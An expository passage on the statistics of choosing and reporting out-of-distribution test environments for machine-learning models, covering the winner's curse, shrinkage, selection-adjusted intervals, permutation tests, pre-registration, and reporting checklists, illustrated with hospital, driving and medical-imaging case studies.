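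### When there are only a few environments

A prediction interval relies on an estimate of how much environments differ, and four or five environments provide very little information about that. The table uses the same hospitals as before. The second column assumes that the team happens to estimate the spread correctly. The third gives the chance that the team estimates the spread as zero, which happens when the measured gaps vary no more than they would from noise alone.

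| Hospitals | 95% prediction interval (points) | Chance of estimating no real differences |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±10.2 | 24% |
| 5 | ±7.3 | 18% |
| 10 | ±5.0 | 6% |
| 20 | ±4.4 | 1% |

If the team knew the distribution exactly, the interval would be ±3.9 points. With five hospitals, it is nearly twice as wide. But if the team estimates that there are no real differences, the same formula gives ±2.3 points, which is far too narrow.

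The epilepsy study has this problem. Its five gaps give a prediction interval of roughly ±0.15. AUROC at the training sites was about 0.93, so the favourable end of the interval would require an AUROC of 1.08, above the maximum of 1. The formula assumes normally distributed gaps, which is a poor approximation so close to the maximum. According to *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data*, non-normal performance can make prediction intervals unreliable, and the choice of measurement scale also matters.

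Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, tested the interval by simulating 10,000 sets of studies for each of many situations. With ten studies of equal size, the 95% interval contained the true effect in a new study 95% of the time when the real variance was ten times the noise variance, but only 88% of the time when the two variances were equal. In the hospital example, the real variance is about 1.6 times the noise variance, so the team should expect the interval to contain the true effect somewhat less than 95% of the time.

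A method whose prediction intervals cover 95% of the true distribution on average can still mislead in a single case. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, examined how much of the true distribution each simulated interval covered. In one scenario with five studies and large real differences between them, about 60% of the intervals from the method with the best average covered more than 99% of the distribution. A few covered only 20% to 60%, which brought the average down to 95%. Most of these intervals are wider than necessary, while some cover far too little, and a reader can't tell which kind a published interval is. With only five environments, showing the five results is more informative than relying on the interval.

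The training sets in leave-one-environment-out evaluation overlap, which adds to the uncertainty. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning* that this overlap makes the scores correlated, so their standard deviation doesn't automatically give a valid measure of uncertainty. If the correlation between each pair of the ten gaps were 0.1, the standard error of their average would rise from 0.8 points to 1.1. More random seeds wouldn't fix this, because they would reuse the same hospitals.

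### Choosing and reporting on different patients

A team that wants to report one hard hospital can use *sample splitting* to avoid the winner's curse. The team randomly divides each hospital's patients into two halves, uses the first half to find the hospital with the largest gap, and reports the gap in that hospital's second half. Luck in the first half can affect which hospital the team picks, but it doesn't bias the gap measured in the second half.

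With 250 patients for choosing, the standard error at each hospital is 2.3 points. The chosen hospital then has an average true gap of 1.54 × 2²/√(2² + 2.3²), or 2.0 points. The second half of the data estimates this gap without bias, but the average gap over all ten hospitals is still zero. The chosen hospital's average true gap was 2.4 points in the original example, and it is smaller here because half the data identify the hardest hospital less reliably. Using half the data also makes the estimate less precise.

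| Patients used to choose | Patients used to report | Average true gap at the chosen hospital (points) | Standard error of the reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 250 | 250 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 400 | 100 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 500 new patients | 2.4 | 1.6 |

None of the first three splits works well here, because the standard error is larger than the gap they are meant to measure. Collecting data from new patients at the chosen hospital is clearly better, if the team can do it.

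Splitting the patients doesn't remove training noise if the team uses the same trained models for both halves. Suppose each hospital has its own training run, as in leave-one-environment-out, and training adds 1.5 points of noise. The chosen hospital's true gap then averages 1.8 points, but the team measures 2.9 on the second half, because the model from the unlucky run that helped the hospital get chosen also makes mistakes on the new patients. The team has to retrain with new seeds before scoring the second half.

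The halves must also contain different patients, not just different scans of the same patients. Otherwise an unusual patient can affect both the choice and the reported gap.

### Shrinking the largest gap

*Shrinkage* uses all 500 patients. The team takes the difference between the hospital's gap and the average gap, and multiplies it by the share of the variance that is real:

*t*²/(*t*² + *s*²) = 4/(4 + 2.55) = 0.61.

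This turns 3.9 points into 2.4. If the average gap were 5 points and the largest 8.9, the corrected gap would be 5 + 0.61 × 3.9, or 7.4. The same factor applies to the other nine hospitals. If the hospitals have different numbers of patients, each has its own *s* and factor, and results from small hospitals shrink the most.

In the haemorrhage study, shrinkage using the real variance implied by the published results would move the c-statistic from 0.52 to about 0.57 in IMASH and from 0.66 to about 0.70 in Leeds. The model would still fail in IMASH, but its c-statistic in Leeds would be fairly close to the average of 0.74.

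The team needs an estimate of *t*, and the standard deviation of the measured gaps is too large. Ten equally good hospitals would still show a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) found that measures commonly used to compare a model's performance between demographic groups ignore this and so exaggerate the differences. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives a correction that goes back to a 1954 paper by Cochran:

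estimated *t*² = variance of the measured gaps − average *s*²,

with negative results replaced by zero. In the example this is 6.55 − 2.55 = 4.

The estimated shrinkage factor is unreliable with only ten hospitals. If the team repeated the whole study many times, 95% of its estimates would lie between 0 and 0.82, although the right value is 0.61. The corrected gap of 2.4 points is therefore much less certain than it looks.

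Shrinkage can also go wrong when the true gaps aren't normally distributed. If nine hospitals are alike and the tenth has an unusual scanner, the formula will pull the tenth toward the other nine even though its gap is real. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, found a severe version of this problem in simulations based on estimates of economic mobility in American neighbourhoods. They calculated 95% intervals for the selected neighbourhoods in 50 regions, using a shrinkage method that assumes a normal distribution. The intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the region.

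### Intervals that allow for the selection

Other corrections don't require the true gaps to follow any particular distribution. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of candidates. At a single hospital chosen in advance, a gap is significant at the one-sided 5% level if it exceeds 2.6 points. With ten candidates, each test uses a 0.5% level, which raises the threshold to 4.1 points. If the hospitals are all equally good, the higher threshold reduces the chance of at least one false alarm from 40% to 5%.

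The team can also calculate *simultaneous* intervals, which are wide enough that all ten contain their true gaps in 95% of studies. The interval for the hospital with the largest gap therefore contains its true gap at least that often, however the team picked the hospital. The usual 95% interval around 3.9 points runs from 0.8 to 7.0 points, while the simultaneous one runs from −0.6 to 8.4. Both are centred on 3.9, so a reader who looks only at the midpoint will still overestimate the gap.

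Andrews and colleagues correct the estimate itself. The winning hospital's measured gap had to be larger than the second-largest gap, so they estimate its true gap as the value that would make the observed gap the median of all possible measurements above that second-largest gap. This estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, whatever the true gaps are.

How much this changes the 3.9 points depends on the runner-up:

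| Second-largest measured gap (points) | Corrected estimate for the hospital with the largest gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 3.6 | −1.7 |

When the winner is far ahead, luck probably didn't decide the choice, and the correction is tiny. When the runner-up is close, the correction can produce absurd values, such as a model that does better at the apparently worst hospital than in-distribution. It can also make the intervals extremely wide. In the neighbourhood data, they averaged 1.1 percentile points without correction and 21.5 with it. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid by default, which uses a simultaneous interval to limit the size of the correction. Its intervals averaged 3.6 percentile points. Their recommendation seems right for most benchmarks, although the hybrid guarantees 95% coverage only on average over the hospitals that might have been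 selected.

*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) tries to guarantee coverage for the candidates a team has selected, including when there are several winners. This could suit a benchmark that keeps the three hardest of seven datasets. In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) developed an interval that adjusts for the candidates close to the winner but not for those far behind. It also allows any dependence between the errors, which is useful when the training sets overlap. The lowest scores in a ranking have the same bias with the opposite sign, and Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) provide corrections for it in *Inference for Losers*.

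The main example in *Inference on Winners* also shows what these methods leave out. JOBSTART was a randomized trial of job training for American high-school dropouts at 13 sites. The effect on earnings was small and statistically insignificant at every site except San Jose, where trainees earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The US Department of Labor then tested the San Jose model at 12 new sites, where trainees earned $1,135 less than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

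Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse, which comes from selecting on noisy results, can't explain the failure at the new sites. In simulations of the trial, the usual estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time, but San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that the corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. San Jose also had advantages that the new sites may have lacked, including close connections with local employers and a high-wage labour market. Even after correction for noise, the estimate was probably about right for San Jose but a poor guide to results elsewhere.

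### Regrouping patients at random

A team can also measure how large a gap its own selection procedure finds when the environments don't differ. The procedure is a permutation test, and it needs no formula for the noise:

1. Write down the complete selection procedure, including every splitting variable and every candidate the team tried, and record the gap it selected.
2. Pool the test cases from all the candidate hospitals. Keep all the scans of one patient, or all the patches from one slide, together as a single unit.
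3. Shuffle these units and divide them at random into pseudo-hospitals of the same sizes as the real ones.
4. Run the complete selection procedure on the pseudo-hospitals and record the gap it selects.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times.
6. Count the regroupings in which the selected gap was at least as large as the real one. Add one to this count and to the number of regroupings, then divide the first by the second to get the p-value.

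In the example, the largest gap among ten pseudo-hospitals averages 2.5 points and reaches 3.9 in about one regrouping in 20. A largest gap of 3.9 points is therefore only borderline significant, even though the hospitals do differ. A test based on the largest gap would detect true differences of this size only about half the time. Comparing the spread of all ten gaps with the spread after regrouping would detect them about two-thirds of the time, because it uses every hospital's result. A p-value above 0.05 is therefore weak evidence that the hospitals are alike.

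Step 2 must keep each patient's data together. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which provide only 30 independent units for a claim about new people. Similarly, the 500 scans at each hospital in the earlier example provide only 100 independent units because they come from 100 patients. In that example, chance alone produces a largest gap of 4.3 points on average. Shuffling individual scans would put the 5% threshold at about 3.9 points, so the team would usually find a "significant" difference between identical hospitals.

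If the team tests one trained model everywhere, it can do all the regrouping with stored predictions. In leave-one-environment-out evaluation, each hospital has its own training run, so shuffling stored predictions mixes results from different runs, and a single unlucky run would look like a real difference between hospitals. Retraining on every set of pseudo-hospitals would solve this fully, but 1,000 regroupings of ten hospitals would take 10,000 training runs. Averaging each hospital's results over several seeds before regrouping takes less compute and removes much of the problem.

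A small p-value means the hospitals probably differ, perhaps in the difficulty of their cases. If the team knows which cases are hard, it can shuffle them separately from the easy ones, so that every pseudo-hospital keeps the original mix of hard and easy cases. A gap that is still unusually large must have some other cause. Neither version of the test can show that the selected hospital is typical.

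### Candidates that nobody recorded

All of these corrections need the results the team didn't select. Shrinkage uses the average and spread of all the gaps, the method of Andrews and colleagues uses the runner-up, and the regrouping test has to repeat every choice. If a paper reports only one hospital and its gap, a reader can't apply any of them.

A statistical correction is also too weak if it leaves out some of the hospitals tried. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good hospitals but remembers or reports only four, and applies a Bonferroni correction for four. The chance of a false alarm is then 22% instead of 5%. Sample splitting is less vulnerable, because the second half of the data gives an unbiased gap for the chosen hospital however many others the team tried, provided nobody looked at that half while choosing. A reader usually can't check this unless the team committed to the split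 in advance.

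## How should test environments be assigned and reported?

A team can avoid most of these problems by choosing its test environments before it trains a model and reporting the results whatever they are. This takes very little effort and gives readers a record to compare with the finished paper.

### Writing the plan before training

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes registering a prediction study in two steps. Before training, researchers write down the research question, the outcome, the features, how they will construct the training and test data, the metrics and the baselines. They may check the data for missing values or odd entries before this step, but may not examine how features relate to outcomes. After training and before testing, they add the final model settings, say whether they have already accessed the test data,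 and list any changes to the plan. Registries such as OSF and AsPredicted time-stamp each document.

The template needs an addition for out-of-distribution (OOD) tests. Its example test set is a random 20% of the *Titanic*'s passengers, which is in-distribution. An OOD plan also has to name the candidate environments and the rule for choosing among them. The table gives an example for a network of ten hospitals.

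| What to write down | Example |
|---|---|
| Population the claim covers | Hospitals that join the network later |
| Candidates | All ten current hospitals |
| Rule | Hold out the hospital that joined most recently |
| Replacement | If it has fewer than 1,500 test patients, use the one that joined before it |
| Training procedure | ERM with five random seeds, tuned only on the other nine hospitals |
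| Metric | Accuracy, with the decision threshold set on validation patients from the nine |
| ID comparison | New patients from the nine, plus a mixed-to-test comparison |
| Smallest gap that matters | 3 points |
| Results already known | Any published scores for these hospitals |

The last row matters because many robustness studies use public data. A team that has read which hospital is hardest can write a rule that happens to select it, and readers can't detect this from the time stamp.

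The plan should name the metric because the choice can change the finding. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting shares of a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be almost 100% accurate, because few posts get that many. When the task is to predict the number of shares, the model explains only about 35% of the variance.

Some evidence suggests that registration changes what researchers do. Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the template in 90-minute sessions to predict depression in teenagers. Several needed reminders to commit to a choice. One wanted to register both a classification and a regression, and another registered one way of filling in missing values but later preferred a different one. Hofman and colleagues think several students might have produced biased estimates without the template. But the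 study had no comparison group, and the students received a ready-made test set, so it doesn't show whether registration improves the choice of environments.

### Splitting driving scenes by their characteristics

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for models that predict how road users will move. It holds out 15% of about 45,000 recorded driving scenes for testing in four ways, one at random and three based on characteristics of the scenes. None of the four uses a model's errors.

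The table shows how results on the held-out scenes differed from those on validation scenes, averaged over five models. Position error is the distance between a road user's final position and the closest of six predictions. A predicted path counts as a collision if it passes within 0.25 metres of another road user's real path.

| Held-out scenes | Change in position error | Change in collision rate |
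|---|---|---|
| Random draw | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Most background road users, with those users then removed | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| Highest safety-relevance score | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Most distinct groups of road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

A team that chose its metric after seeing the results could name either the crowded scenes or the safety-relevant ones as the most damaging shift. The result for crowded scenes is also hard to interpret because the test scenes differ from the training scenes both in how crowded they were and in having road users removed, which leaves fewer to collide with.

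Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per split and attributed all the differences to the shift. That goes too far, because even with the random draw, one model's collision rate changed by 7% and another's rate of missed predictions by 5%.

The random split could also help separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the test scenes. Judging by the published overlap, about 1,000 of the safety-relevant test scenes are also in the random test set. Navarro and colleagues could score the models trained on the random split on those scenes. This would give a mixed-to-test comparison without new training.

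### Distinct inputs can still be untypical

Choosing the environment with the most distinctive inputs keeps noise in the outcomes from affecting the choice, but that environment may not be typical. Navarro and colleagues call their held-out road layouts "topologically atypical". Many are long, straight roads, and the simplest model, whose only input is a vehicle's own past movement, had a position error 4.5% lower on the held-out layouts than on its validation scenes.

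The effect of choosing a test environment for its distinctiveness depends on how strongly distinctiveness correlates with the true gap. For example, ten hospitals might have true gaps with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, and the correlation might be 0.5. If distinctiveness and the gap are both normally distributed, the most distinctive hospital has an expected gap of 0.5 × 1.54 × 2, or about 1.5 points, where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten standard normal draws. All of that gap is real, but it overestimates the gap at an ordinary hospital by about 1.5 points.

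### Choosing external centres for an anal cancer model

In *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, Theophanous, Lønne and colleagues (2026) predicted outcomes after treatment for anal cancer. They trained models on data from 1,428 patients at 14 centres by *federated learning*, in which each centre keeps its patient records and shares only model parameters. They then tested the models on 277 patients at two more centres, which they chose for cohort size, completeness of records and location (one is in Europe and the other in Australia).

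The results give no sign of a drop at the external centres. The c-index is the chance that a model correctly ranks two patients by how soon an event such as death occurs.

| Outcome | c-index, leaving out each of the 14 centres in turn | c-index, two external centres |
|---|---|---|
| Overall survival | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Control of the cancer in and around the original site | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Freedom from distant metastases | 0.66 | 0.79 |

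The external scores are uncertain because only 30 external patients developed distant metastases, which gives the 0.79 a standard error of roughly 0.05 if the c-index behaves like AUROC. The two centres may also be easier than most. Their tumours averaged 40 cubic centimetres, against 71 at the training centres, and a model may do better where records are more complete. Readers can take this into account because Theophanous and colleagues state their criteria and also report the leave-one-centre-out results.

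It is less clear when they fixed the criteria. The protocol, *Development and validation of prognostic models for anal cancer outcomes* (Theophanous, Lønne and colleagues, 2022), sets out leave-one-centre-out validation across 18 centres, but its main text doesn't mention separate external centres or a rule for choosing them. Reporting the date they fixed the criteria would have settled the question.

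### When the planned environment shows no gap

If the planned hospital shows no gap, the team should report that as its main result. Suppose accuracy at the hospital is about 85%, and the measured gap is 0.5 points. With 1,500 patients, the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 2.3 points, so the team can rule out the 3-point gap that its plan named as the smallest that matters. With 500 patients, the interval would run from −2.6 to 3.6, and the team could only conclude that its test was too small. (The example plan requires 1,500 patients because that gives about a 90% chance of ruling out a 3-point gap if the true gap is zero.)

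The team may then look for a gap elsewhere, as long as it calls the search exploratory. If it finds one, it needs to confirm the gap on new patients from that hospital and with new training runs before treating it as established.

The planned result should stay in the abstract and the main table, not in an appendix, where TableShift reported its null result for sepsis. Zhang and colleagues reported their null result for the South more openly.

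### How the split changed a pneumonia benchmark

Researchers also need to report the split when they reuse someone else's dataset. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) examines a popular collection of children's chest X-rays labelled as normal or pneumonia. The collection comes with an official test set of 624 images. Some researchers use that set, while others pool all the images and divide them again at random.

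To find out what difference this makes, Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier using only properties of the image file, such as dimensions, file size and compression settings, and not the X-ray itself. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on pneumonia cases and on normal cases, so guessing gives 50%. The classifier scored 99.2% in cross-validation within the training set and 49.6% on the official test set.

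The two kinds of training image must therefore have been stored or processed differently, and this difference doesn't carry over to the test set. A random split of the pooled images puts files with the same telltale properties in both the training and test sets, so a model can score higher by using them. The official split tests whether a model still works without them. Vangala and colleagues didn't establish that any neural network uses this shortcut.

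They also trained a classifier to tell which set an image came from. Its AUROC was 0.697 overall and 0.898 for normal X-rays alone, compared with 0.542 when they tried to distinguish their own training and validation sets. The official test set is thus somewhat out-of-distribution, but the dataset's documentation doesn't explain why, so it's unclear which population a score on it applies to.

Published scores come from both kinds of split. Vangala and colleagues cite accuracies of 93.7% and 98.8% from studies that pooled the images, while one of their own best networks reached 85.8% on the official test set. The models differ too, so the split may not account for the whole difference.

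Their claim that evaluation choices matter more than the choice of network is weaker. They report a spread in AUROC of 0.026 among eight pretrained networks, but the scores in their table range from 0.893 to 0.974, a spread of 0.081. Retraining a whole network instead of only its last layer changed AUROC by 0.044 on average, which is more than the reported spread but less than the spread in the table. The findings about the split don't depend on this comparison.

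### What existing guidelines require

Two recent checklists cover much of what a reader needs. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) has 27 items for studies of clinical prediction models. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) has 32 items for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. The table lists the relevant item numbers.

| Information | TRIPOD+AI | REFORMS |
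|---|---|---|
| Population the claim covers | 3b | 1a |
| Why the test data are suitable | 5a | 3c, 3g |
| How training and test data differ | 16, 20c | No specific item |
| Uncertainty of the results | 23a | 7b |
| Differences in performance between environments | 12d, 23b | No specific item |
| Protocol and registration | 18c, 18d | No specific item |
| Which environments were candidates | None | None |
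| Rule for choosing among them, and when the team fixed it | None | None |
| Splits that the team tried and dropped | None | None |

The closest item in TRIPOD+AI is 5a, where Collins and colleagues ask authors to give "the rationale for using these data, and representativeness of the data". In item 16, they ask authors to identify differences between the development and evaluation data. In item 23b, they ask for variation between hospitals or countries, but only "if examined", so a team that tested at one site has nothing to report.

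In REFORMS, item 8a is "Evidence of external validity", and item 8b covers "Contexts in which the authors do not expect the study's findings to hold". Item 4a, on excluded samples and the reasons for excluding them, comes close to covering discarded environments. But Kapoor and colleagues explain it in terms of outliers and subsets of a dataset, so a team that ran a whole split and then dropped it could easily think the item doesn't apply. REFORMS also isn't designed for research on machine-learning methods, which includes most robustness benchmarks, although Kapoor and colleagues say parts of it could be useful there.

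A team could therefore choose the hospital with the largest gap and complete either checklist truthfully without mentioning how it chose. A team that picks the easiest hospital to make its model look good could do the same.

### What a paper should disclose

Six disclosures would fill this hole, and most papers could fit them into one paragraph and a table:

- all the candidate environments, including any that the team left out for lack of data;
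- the rule for choosing among them, and whether the team fixed it before or after seeing any model's results;
- every gap that the team measured, with its uncertainty and the ID score behind it;
- any splits, splitting variables or datasets that the team tried and discarded, with the reasons;
- the reference model, if anyone's results influenced the choice, including results from earlier papers;
- the population that the claim covers.

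A team that uses an existing benchmark can cite its builders for the first five items if the builders reported them, but the team is always responsible for the last one.

Disclosure can change a finding a good deal. Imagine a study that tests a model at ten hospitals outside its training data, with 500 patients at each. Accuracy is 88% in-distribution and ranges from 79% to 89% at the ten hospitals. The abstract might read:

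> Accuracy fell by 9 points at an unseen hospital, showing that the model is not robust to distribution shift.

With disclosure, it would read:

> Accuracy fell by an average of 2.6 points at ten unseen hospitals (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 4.7). Changes ranged from a 1-point gain to a 9-point drop at Hospital J, which we singled out after seeing all ten results.

The new version still includes the 9-point drop, but readers can now see that it is unusual. It also doesn't mention distribution shift, because the study made no mixed-to-test comparison and Hospital J's patients may be harder to classify. The confidence interval applies to other hospitals only if these ten resemble them.

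### Judging a gap when the paper discloses none of this

Many published gaps come with no explanation of how the test environment was chosen. A reader can start by counting the environments that were available, which the dataset's documentation usually lists. Suppose a paper reports a 4-point gap at one hospital with 400 patients and accuracy of about 85%, and the dataset contains ten such hospitals. The standard error is 1.8 points. If the true gap were zero at all ten, the largest observed gap would average 2.7 points and would exceed 4.6 only 5% of the time, so a 4-point gap could easily be noise. With 4,000 patients at each hospital, the 5% threshold would be about 1.5 points and the gap would almost certainly be real, but the hospital could still be the worst of the ten.

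The reason for a split can also suggest whether the authors searched for a performance gap. Authors who hold out the latest year or the only foreign hospital could have made that choice without training a model. It is more worrying if a dataset identifies hospitals but the authors split it by a less obvious variable, or if they hold out different regions in similar tasks without explaining why. These signs don't prove that the authors searched for a gap, but they are a reason to check whether other papers have split the same data differently.

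If the data and code are public, the best check is to hold out the other environments too. For models of tabular data, this may take only a few minutes of computing. If the published hospital turned out to have the largest gap of the ten, that wouldn't show that the authors chose it for its gap, since a random draw would pick that hospital a tenth of the time. But the reader would have the other nine gaps and could calculate the average that the paper left out.
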